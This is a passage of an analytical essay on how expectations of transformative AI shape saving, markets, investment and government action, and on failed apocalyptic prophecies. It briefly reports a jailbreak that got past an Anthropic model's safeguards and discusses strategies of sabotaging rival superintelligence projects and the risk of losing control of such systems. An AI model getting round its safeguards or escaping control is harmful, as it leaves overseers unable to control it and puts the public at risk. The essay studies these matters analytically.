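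*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong 2025), an article in The Atlantic, describes researchers who acted on the pessimistic forecast and stopped saving for retirement. This may be consistent with their beliefs, but it could cost them a lot if they are wrong. A 35-year-old who stops putting $5,000 a year into a pension for ten years will have about $100,000 less at 65, if the money would have earned 3% a year after inflation. Even someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% a year should expect about a 60% chance of surviving the ten years, and will probably want the money if the danger has passed by then.

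Optimists who stop saving take a different risk. Even if AI makes the world very rich, they may not get a share, and in Maresca's model people without wealth would get the least. Both groups are betting that they won't grow old in an ordinary future with bills to pay. Saving too much is the safer mistake, because a household that saves for a transformation that never comes still has the money.

Nobody knows how common any of this is. Russett and Slemrod's survey could be repeated cheaply with questions about AI, but nobody seems to have done so. Few voters treat AI as a priority, which suggests that few have changed their pensions because of it.

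### The Citrini scare

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as if in June 2028. In it, AI has replaced masses of office workers, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 stock index has fallen by 38% (summarized in Lichtenberg, 2026). The essay describes a cycle in which companies lay people off, the unemployed spend less, and companies respond to weaker sales by buying still more AI. Citrini labeled it "a scenario, not a prediction", and it contained no new facts.

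The next day, the Dow Jones index fell 1.66% and the S&P 500 fell 1.04%, Towfighi reports for CNN in *Dow tumbles more than 800 points*. Shares in several companies that Citrini had named fell much further.

| Company | Fall on February 23 | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| KKR, an investment firm | 8.9% | Worry about private lending |
| American Express | 7.2% | None reported |
| DoorDash, a food delivery company | 6.6% | None reported |
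| IBM | 13.2% | Anthropic's post on modernizing old software |

The fall in IBM shares was mostly a response to an existing product, so it should not count as an effect of the essay. That day Anthropic described how its Claude model could help modernize programs in COBOL, an old programming language, and most of IBM's loss would have happened even without the belief.

The fall in the overall market had several other plausible causes. On the Friday, the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's tariffs, and over the weekend he announced new ones of 15%. Investors were also nervous about private lending and a possible war with Iran. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* describes the essay as one catalyst among others, and the Financial Times, quoted in Fortune (2026), saw "an expensive market that is looking for an excuse to fall". The larger falls in the named companies are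 the best evidence that the essay mattered, because a general tariff would not affect them in particular. But Citrini had chosen them because AI seemed to threaten their business, so other investors may have been about to reach the same conclusion.

A scenario can move prices without anybody panicking, because a share price is a kind of average over possible futures. If investors think one of those futures would cut the market by 38%, and they raise its probability by 2.7 percentage points, the average falls by 1%, which was the S&P 500's entire loss that day. An essay with no new facts can do this by drawing attention to a possibility that people had not thought through. Like Merton's depositors, investors may also act on what they expect others to do, and sell even if they don't believe the essay.

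James van Geelen, who founded Citrini, told Bloomberg that he would not have made the essay free if he had known how the market would react, according to Oninvest. He thought investors were already worried about what AI would do to existing companies. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman makes a similar point about the 1938 radio play of The War of the Worlds, which frightened some Americans when they were already anxious about the Depression and the approach of war.

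Krugman thinks the essay's economics are wrong because companies that AI makes more productive will lower their prices, leaving their customers with more to spend elsewhere. Halperin also objects that the income from that production has to go to somebody, who will spend or invest it. Demand could still collapse if the people who lost out had large debts and had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, but Krugman sees no evidence of that. The argument is persuasive in theory, though it is little comfort to workers who lose their jobs.

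The episode did little damage. It was only the Dow's worst day in a month, and TheStreet Pro describes broad buying the day after. The fall was 1% and had several causes, so it doesn't support the idea that the "Citrini effect", in which one newsletter sets off a rout, is now a bigger danger to markets than AI itself. A commentator cited by the CHRO Association raises that possibility. A scare would do more harm if it hit investors who had borrowed heavily and had to sell as prices dropped.

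Later falls in 2026 had more to do with events. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, dropped 147 points on September 14 after AI executives called for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The call gave investors real information, since a slowdown might have reduced those companies' earnings. In November the Dow fell 1,100 points in a day, which CBS News' *Stocks plunge as investors take cover amid growing uncertainty* (2026) attributes to worries about the growth of AI and other risks.

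### Investment driven by AI hopes

The largest investments reflect optimism about AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasters expected them to spend roughly double that in 2026. The Wachters conclude that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

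Spending on this scale makes sense only if the firms expect AI to bring in far more money than it does now. On Halperin's reading, bond investors do not share this expectation. He notes that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, because they expect another industrial revolution soon. Some of the spending, though it is hard to say how much, would happen even if everyone expected AI to be merely useful, since AI companies already have paying customers and Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year.

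A company that is unsure AI will pay off may also invest heavily because it fears that a rival will succeed first. As with the competition between Maresca's households, the companies may together build more than they can use without any of them gaining a lead.

High share prices are not a clear sign of hope either. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote apart from its preface, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI. If that happens, the shares will be worth a great deal just when they need the money. These investors could dread AI and still push up the share prices of the companies that make it. The paper doesn't test its model against data, but the motive is plausible and fits with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that investors respond to AI news in ways that a simple forecast of prosperity doesn't explain.

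The main danger is the borrowing. Halperin points out that Meta issued about $27 billion of bonds at once, and that the demand for money to build data centers is probably raising interest rates already. A family that never thinks about AI may therefore pay more for its mortgage because other people have high expectations for the technology. If the profits disappoint, both lenders and shareholders would lose money. The economist Marco Annunziata, whose response to Citrini the CHRO Association also summarizes, believes investors worry more that AI will pay off too slowly to justify the capital than that it will cause a sudden upheaval.

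The closest precedent is the technology boom of the 1990s, which Krugman notes caused a recession only when it ended. Halperin thinks something similar is quite plausible now, with a surge of growth and large revenues, but growth well short of 30% a year. AI would then be a success by any ordinary standard, but companies that had borrowed in expectation of a new industrial revolution could still fail.

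## How governments could overreact

A company that borrows too much because of a mistaken forecast can go bankrupt, but a government that acts on one can ban a technology, spend taxpayers' money for decades or attack another country. Most of the people harmed will never have believed the forecast. A policy panic is a hasty government measure that goes beyond what the evidence available at the time supports. A government that expects transformative AI could panic by racing to build superintelligence before a rival does, by sabotaging the rival's project, or by imposing emergency controls at home.

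Whether a measure was a panic depends on the evidence available at the time, not on whether the danger came. A government that acted on bad evidence panicked even if its guess turned out to be right.

### How an issue becomes an emergency

Securitization means treating an issue as a threat to survival, so that extraordinary measures seem justified. Ole Wæver coined the term in the 1990s and developed the theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, an official, expert or campaigner claims that something people value, such as a nation or humanity, will not survive unless the government acts at once. Securitization succeeds only if the audience, which may be voters, legislators or the security services, accepts the claim and tolerates measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy or rule by decree. The threat can be real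 or imaginary. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can argue over them.

Forecasts of superintelligence suit this process well because the predicted threat is to human survival and short timelines leave little room for debate. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that once people believe extinction is at stake, public deliberation looks like "a luxury we cannot afford."

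American officials have begun to use the term "superintelligence." Three federal bodies referred to "American SI companies" (SI stands for superintelligence) in a notice of December 2, 2026, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). President Trump has also chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force," as VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The use of the term is weak evidence of overreaction, which depends on whether officials took extraordinary measures and what evidence they had for them.

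### The missile gap

The clearest case of a government racing to catch a rival that was not actually ahead began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead. In August 1958 US intelligence officials estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The estimate described what Soviet industry could build, but politicians and journalists often treated it as a forecast of what the Soviets would build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would receive many of the missiles built in response, made the highest estimates.

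John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap," the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in long-range missiles. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, because American spy planes had found few signs of Soviet launch sites, but he would not make that intelligence public. Spy satellites began to return photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 the official estimate of Soviet launchers had fallen to between 10 and 25, and historians now put the number at four, fewer than the United States had.

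By then the fear had speeded up American missile programs, and officials did not cancel them when it proved groundless. The United States ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. It had real reasons to fear the Soviet Union and would have built many of these anyway, so only part of the build-up counts as a harm of the mistaken belief. But that part helped provoke a Soviet response. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to catch up cheaply. The Soviets then built so many that they had about 1,600 intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054 when the two countries froze their numbers in 1972. The American build-up had helped create a real missile gap, much as in Merton's example of two nations that each expect war.

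Governments could make a similar mistake about AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, also began out of fear of a rival, Nazi Germany. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but the project continued.

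Governments can now count a rival's data centers from satellite images, but those images don't reveal better algorithms, so estimates of the rival's progress could stay wrong for longer than the missile estimates did. The danger of China or the United States gaining a decisive lead may still be real. A government that races for that reason should at least decide beforehand what evidence would make it stop.

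### How a belief alone can trigger an attack

A government that can't win the race may consider sabotaging its rival. In the simplest calculation, it acts if

probability that the rival wins a decisive lead × chance that sabotage works × loss avoided > cost of sabotage.

Suppose a state would lose 100 units of whatever it values if a rival won, and that it could give up 8 units to sabotage the rival, with a 50% chance of success. If its leaders put the probability of the rival winning at 10%, the expected benefit of sabotage is 5 units, so they hold back. At 20%, the expected benefit is 10 units, so they act. The threshold is 16%. A persuasive briefing could move their estimate across that threshold even if nothing had changed at the rival's laboratory.

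The table shows what happens when the other numbers change.

| What leaders believe | Probability of rival's victory | Loss avoided | Expected gain | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival will probably fail | 10% | 100 | 5 | 8 | Hold back |
| The rival has a fair chance | 20% | 100 | 10 | 8 | Act |
| The rival will probably fail, but its victory would be ten times worse | 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 8 | Act |
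| The rival has a fair chance, but sabotage carries a 5% risk of a war that would cost 500 | 20% | 100 | 10 | 33 | Hold back |

If leaders think defeat would be ten times worse, they will act on a probability as low as 1.6%. At stakes that high, nearly any evidence seems sufficient, which also makes the argument for individual violence tempting. The risk of war in the last row adds 25 to the harm from attacking and raises the threshold for acting to 66%. A leader who considers the stakes but ignores the risk of retaliation will therefore attack far too readily.

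Governments can also easily overestimate the chance that sabotage works, because a rival can rebuild. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack drove Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons program. If sabotage only postpones the loss, it may gain a government much less than it expects.

### Sabotage as deterrence

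Some strategists think that states will inevitably reason like this and should plan for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that builds superintelligence will either control it, and could then overpower its rivals, or lose control of it, which could endanger everyone. Either way, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains, rivals have a reason to sabotage the project first. If every state expects sabotage, the threat may be enough to deter them all from trying to build superintelligence.

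The name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other would retaliate. The sabotage could range from spying and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because a rival would notice it and respond. As evidence that states consider preventive action, they cite American deliberations about crippling China's nuclear program. They also note that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, contemplated such action against the Soviet Union after the Second World War.

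The Chinese example is mixed evidence for this argument. American officials seriously considered an attack, partly because they expected a nuclear-armed China to be reckless. President Johnson's advisers decided against it in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the following month. An attack would have risked a war over a forecast of recklessness that turned out to be wrong.

Critics at MIRI, at the think tank RAND and at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have other objections, which Longterm Wiki, a reference site, summarizes. A state may not be able to see how far a rival has got, nobody has agreed which step would justify sabotage, and a limited attack could escalate. They also doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. I would put most weight on a difference in timing

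Nuclear deterrence lets a state wait rather than act on a suspicion, because its submarines would survive an attack and could still retaliate. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to act on a forecast, before its rival succeeds.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory about it, and that the right stabilizing measures could make those threats less dangerous. This is a fair answer to critics who think the theory itself creates the danger, but it does not address the problem of mistaken beliefs. Deterrence would need some way for each state to check what the other is building, as satellites eventually allowed for missiles.

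### Who gains from alarm

Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and war at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks security officials should not plan around AGI at all. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero." He argues that war depends on judgment about goals and values, which machines lack. He also notes that a writer can derive any conclusion from contradictory premises, and he finds such contradictions in a book on AI that Henry Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and others. In one passage AI leaves leaders unable to trust their best intelligence, and in another it kills with little uncertainty.

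His near-zero probability was bold in November 2025 and looks much less plausible now that AI has solved problems mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. His point about incentives holds up better. Companies that sell AI, contractors that sell weapons and officials who want bigger budgets gain from exaggerating the threat. He compares it with cybersecurity, where talk of catastrophic attacks drew attention away from everyday espionage. The Air Force's missile estimates fit the same pattern. But people can also profit from a true warning, so a motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim rather than reject it.

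In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) describe the public's fear of AI as a moral panic, meaning outrage far out of proportion to the harm a supposed threat does. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account, the press exaggerates a minor incident, public figures condemn a group of outsiders, and the authorities bring in controls that outlast the fear. Luccioni and LaCroix think the panic over AI is inverted, because the loudest warnings come from the people who build it. Warning that a product could destroy civilization advertises how powerful it is. They also argue that laws aimed at "AI" must fail, because the word covers technologies with little in common.

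The events of 2026 fit this account badly. Anthropic's announcement in April that its new Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities started a process that led the government to force two of the company's models off the market. If the warning was marketing, it hurt the company's business. The government's measures also applied to particular models and particular research, not to AI in general. And calling a fear excessive requires some measure of the harm, which nobody has for a future harm. The critique works better as a caution about controls that remain after the fear has gone.

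### Abundance as a reason to set rules aside

Hope can also make ordinary rules seem too slow, and Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises of a transformed civilization can make regulation look obsolete. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, foresees "radical abundance," with cures for terrible diseases and new sources of energy. O'Sullivan objects that companies use such promises to excuse present harm, as when they answer questions about AI's energy use by saying that AGI may solve climate change. O'Sullivan points to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood of Memphis, where Elon Musk's AI company emits between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants.

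People who want to develop AI quickly have a serious moral argument. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down "will cost lives," because people will die of diseases that it could have cured. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, 20 million more people would die for each year of delay, more than most wars have killed.

The same arithmetic also shows the argument's limits. Twenty million people are 0.25% of the eight billion alive. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The real disagreement is over whether delay would lower the risk, since defenders of the argument can answer that it might not, or that it might hand the lead to someone more careless. The argument also covers only rules that hold back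 the benefits. Requiring filters on a power plant in Memphis would not noticeably delay a cure for cancer, though hundreds of small requirements together might.

It is also hard to tell how much the promise of abundance influences governments. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 predicted a new industrial revolution and called for lighter environmental review of data centers. But Trump had been cutting environmental review for pipelines and roads since his first term, so he would probably have wanted lighter review for data centers even if he didn't believe in transformative AI.

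### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department most likely relied on export controls, the rules on selling sensitive technology abroad. These let officials impose a requirement on one company by letter, with no public notice. Officials had used such letters to keep advanced chips from China, but never to cut off access to an AI model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

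The evidence was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, which reportedly came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. A senior official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

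If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, removing only Anthropic's models achieved very little. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that officials had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. On the public evidence, the order went too far, though officials may have known more than they disclosed.

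The order is weaker evidence that expecting superintelligence makes governments panic. Officials justified it by citing an existing hacking ability, and they were already fighting Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. That conflict and a real but disputed danger could explain the whole episode even if officials weren't expecting superintelligence.

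Officials reversed the order quickly. Two weeks later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press reports. Both models were back on July 1, but the precedent remains. In early June, before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order creating a "voluntary framework" under which companies could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The executive order also ruled out compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, now calls the system "voluntary" in name only. The free-market R Street Institute makes nearly the same complaint, which suggests that the objection is not simply partisan.

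The government has not published the framework for its new system (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders cannot judge how strict it is. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Some of those decisions may have been wise, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether they were careful or panicked.

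### The pause in code-breaking research

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked AI companies in late 2026 to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a New York Times report described in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei was unsure whether every company had agreed. Reuters later reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused, Anthropic as early as October, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026).

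Officials had better evidence here than in June, because it came from the companies themselves. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken the encryption in common use but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. They didn't name any algorithms, so outsiders can't check the findings. But both companies are moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, which they would be very unlikely to do just for show.

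Official statements were less consistent. On December 2 the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA described "a significant threat" in a separate notice that day. A company deciding how fast to replace its encryption could have drawn opposite conclusions from the two statements.

A good argument for pausing even on uncertain evidence is that the government can lift a pause at any time, but nobody can take back a published method for breaking codes. VandeHei calls the step "smart, proactive thinking." But the research may continue elsewhere. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, that discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a foreign government finds the weaknesses first, the pause will have left defenders knowing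 less than they could have.

The rules that may follow would be harder to undo. The NSA is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive code-breaking work with AI, limits on what commercial users can do, and early access for the agency to significant findings. The effects of earlier controls on cryptography lasted longer than intended. In the 1990s, American export rules made companies ship software abroad with deliberately weak encryption. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but many programs kept the weak option, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still use it to break into supposedly secure connections.

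### Why preparation can look like panic

If no one breaks the old encryption in the next few years, the rush to replace it will look foolish, as the Millennium Bug repairs did to many people. The Commerce Department estimated that American companies and governments spent about $100 billion on those repairs. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less and also got through January 1, 2000, without serious trouble, which is the best evidence that the Americans overspent.

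The comparison is not conclusive, because some of those countries relied less on computers and all of them benefited from software that its makers had already repaired for American customers. An error that slipped through also did harm in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome. A danger with a one in five chance of happening can be well worth preparing for, even though the preparation will look wasted four times out of five.

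The FBI also prepared for violence at the turn of the millennium. In the autumn of 1999 it gave police chiefs a report, *Project Megiddo*, on militias, white supremacists and apocalyptic groups that attached special meaning to the year 2000. The FBI admitted it knew of few specific threats. That December, agents arrested two militia members over a plan to blow up propane tanks near Sacramento, California. The most dangerous plot, however, came from outside the groups in the report. Customs inspectors in Washington State caught Ahmed Ressam, who had trained with al-Qaeda, with explosives he meant to use at Los Angeles airport.

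*Project Megiddo* cost little, and the quiet New Year does not show that it was an overreaction. But its value is harder to assess than that of the Y2K computer repairs, because a programmer can run old software with the date set to 2000 and watch it fail, whereas nobody can rerun 1999 without the warning. The report also created a risk that police who expected violence from believers would treat them in ways that provoked it, as happened in the siege at Waco. Keeping files on critics of AI carries the same risk.

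These cases suggest that, as a precaution, officials should write down what evidence they have, how likely they think the harm is and what downsides they expect the measure to have, before the date or the danger passes. Auditors could then judge the decision by what officials knew rather than by how things turned out. This is possible even for secret measures if a court or a congressional committee can see the record.

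### The view that governments have done too little

Many people think that governments are far more likely to do too little about AI than too much. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June executive order created the framework for a workable system but left it voluntary. Days before the order against his company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block models that independent testers find unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favoritism. Most Americans also say in polls that they want AI to slow down.

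The strongest reason for this view is that a needless rule costs money and delays useful products, while a missing rule could, on the worst forecasts, kill everyone. But the third row of the table above relies on the same reasoning to justify attacking another country on a 10% suspicion. High stakes can justify acting on weak evidence only when the action is itself unlikely to cause a disaster and officials can undo it. That condition allows compulsory testing before release but not bombing a data center.

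Opponents of licensing reply that even modest powers grow. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It would rather have companies voluntarily give their models to the Commerce Department's testing center a few weeks before release. The June order supports this warning somewhat, since the company that lost its models was one the administration already disliked, but officials took that step without any licensing law. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process. Officials and Anthropic could have tested the jailbreak against a published threshold, but without one they argued for hours before the government used the bluntest power it had.

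## What happens when the predicted date passes

When a predicted date passes and nothing happens, believers can drop the belief or find a reason why it still holds. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous study of how they respond. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials wrote messages through her hand. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by posing as believers.

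No saucer came, and early on December 21 Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs and the pressure to remove it. People who had sacrificed a great deal for the prophecy found it very hard to believe the prophecy was false, and every new convert would make it seem more likely to be true.

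The psychologists did not expect this after every disconfirmation, the moment when a predicted event clearly fails to happen. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, list the five conditions that the theory requires:

1. Believers are deeply convinced.
2. They have acted on the belief in ways that are hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it.
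4. Undeniable evidence shows that it was wrong.
5. Believers have the support of others who share the belief.

### What the researchers' notes show

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used recently unsealed notes from Festinger's study, held at the University of Michigan, to argue that the book's main claims are false. The theory depends on the group having recruited little before the prophecy failed and eagerly afterward. But Martin's chief followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, had already been publicizing her messages for months. Charles published the prophecy in a magazine and announced a forthcoming book, and Martin quarreled with the local police over her efforts to convert high school students.

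The book also describes similar events differently depending on their date. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who came to the door selling cemetery plots. On December 18, after the first promised saucer did not appear, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for about an hour and a half. The book treats the salesman's visit as part of a period when the group did little recruiting, and the sergeant's as a sign of how much effort it was now making.

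Kelly's most damaging evidence is that Riecken, one of the book's authors, was partly responsible for its best evidence that belief survived the failure. The group called him Brother Henry and waited for his messages, and he wrote in his notes that he could probably have taken over the movement. When no saucer arrived, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a physician who had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, followed him. Riecken asked for help with his own supposed doubts, and Laughead answered that he had given up almost everything and "can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened and began to write the message calling off the flood.

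Afterward the group fell apart. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later taught new followers as Sister Thedra, and the 24 volumes of her teachings that they compiled contain no defense of the prophecy. Festinger's accounts also conflict. The 1956 book counts only eight heavily committed people among the 33 who attended meetings in Michigan, but a year later he wrote that a group of 25 to 30 had "believed completely."

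Kelly's evidence for how far the researchers interfered is strong because it comes from their own notes. His claim that Martin recanted is weaker. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, she suggested that the ascent might have been spiritual, which reinterprets the prophecy instead of abandoning it. The group also had other reasons to scatter. Martin feared that the authorities would commit her to a mental hospital, and a court had taken custody of the Laugheads' youngest daughter. Festinger and his colleagues thought the belief might have spread if not for these troubles. Nobody can settle that from a single group in which about a third of the members were researchers or their observers.

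### Whether the theory survives

Discrediting the study does not discredit cognitive dissonance. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that belief in UFOs is the wrong belief to measure, because Festinger was testing faith in one prophecy and the Laugheads had believed in aliens before they met Martin. The article *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had already criticized scholars for judging Festinger's theory solely by whether disappointed believers recruit.

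The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones replied more broadly in March 2026, in a post that appears in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They point out that thousands of experiments have tested the theory since 1956. In one, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later professed a stronger belief in his divinity. They add that nobody claimed the stronger belief would always appear or would last.

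The experimental evidence for cognitive dissonance theory has problems too. In 2024 a group of laboratories asked students to write essays in favor of higher tuition at their own university. The students' opinions moved toward what they had written, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts a larger change among students who were free to refuse, because those writing under orders have an excuse, and the study found no such difference. The Harmon-Joneses reply that even the students under orders felt fairly free to refuse. They may be right, but they have a professional stake in the theory and offered the explanation after seeing the result.

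A student who writes an essay about tuition gives up very little, so the experiments can support the general theory without showing what people do after losing a job or a home because of a prophecy. Field studies have given little support to the specific claim that disappointed believers recruit harder. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) describes a Pentecostal church that expected nuclear war, whose members spent 42 days in fallout shelters. When about 135 of them came out, their leader asked, "Did you have victory?" and they answered that they did. They reread the prophecies, decided that God had never predicted an attack, and concluded that he had been testing them. The psychologists who observed them reported in a 1962 study that they saw no increase in recruiting.

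### Three movements after their dates

William Miller, an American student of the Bible, predicted that Christ would return in 1843 and then moved the date to 1844. An estimated 50,000 people believed him. On October 22, 1844, the last of his dates, some of them waited until midnight in the barn of a follower, Hiram Edson, in Port Gibson, New York. At dawn several went home in despair. Edson prayed with the rest, and they set out to comfort other believers nearby. On the way he came to think that Miller had the right date but the wrong event, and that Christ had entered the inner room of a sanctuary in heaven that day.

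Nobody can check what happened in heaven, so this explanation could not be disproved. Those who accepted it became the Seventh-day Adventists, who had only about 3,500 members when they formally organized in 1863 but now number more than 20 million. Some Millerites had joined other Adventist churches by 1863, but a great many must have returned to their old congregations or left church altogether. Miller admitted his mistake. Others set new dates, including one in 1854, and fewer people believed each time.

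Jehovah's Witnesses have also survived several failed dates. In the late 1960s their leaders encouraged them to expect the end around 1975, when, by their reckoning, humans would have existed for 6,000 years. Kelly cites a study of Dutch Witnesses which found that the failure hurt recruitment, and an earlier review that found the same for previous dates. The organization has more than eight million active members today. The failed dates evidently reduced recruitment for a time, nearly the opposite of what Festinger predicted, but did not threaten the organization's existence.

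Like Edson, the radio preacher Harold Camping first reinterpreted his failed prediction. After May 21, 2011, passed quietly, he said that God had judged the world spiritually that day and would still destroy it in October. After October passed too, he gave up predicting dates, and in March 2012 he apologized and called the attempt sinful. His network survived but sold several of its largest stations. The apology did not restore the money that some of his followers had spent. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, had put about $140,000 of his savings into advertising the predicted end of the world. Followers like him had shown their conviction by turning down money that they could have collected after May.

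### Twenty failed predictions in Montana

Most studies of failed prophecy cover a single predicted date. Robert Balch, a sociologist at the University of Montana, and his students studied how repeated failures affected a small Baha'i sect between 1980 and 1996. Its founder, Leland Jensen, was a chiropractor who believed God had spoken to him while he was in prison for sexually molesting a 15-year-old patient. Jensen predicted that nuclear war would begin on April 29, 1980, and urged his followers to build shelters. Balch and two students spent that night in the shelters with them.

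By 1995 Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, had made twenty predictions, most of them that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York. The table shows the seven kinds of excuse that Balch and colleagues recorded.

| Excuse | Example |
|---|---|
| The event happened spiritually | When Halley's comet missed the Earth in 1986, Jensen said that a "spiritual stone" had struck it |
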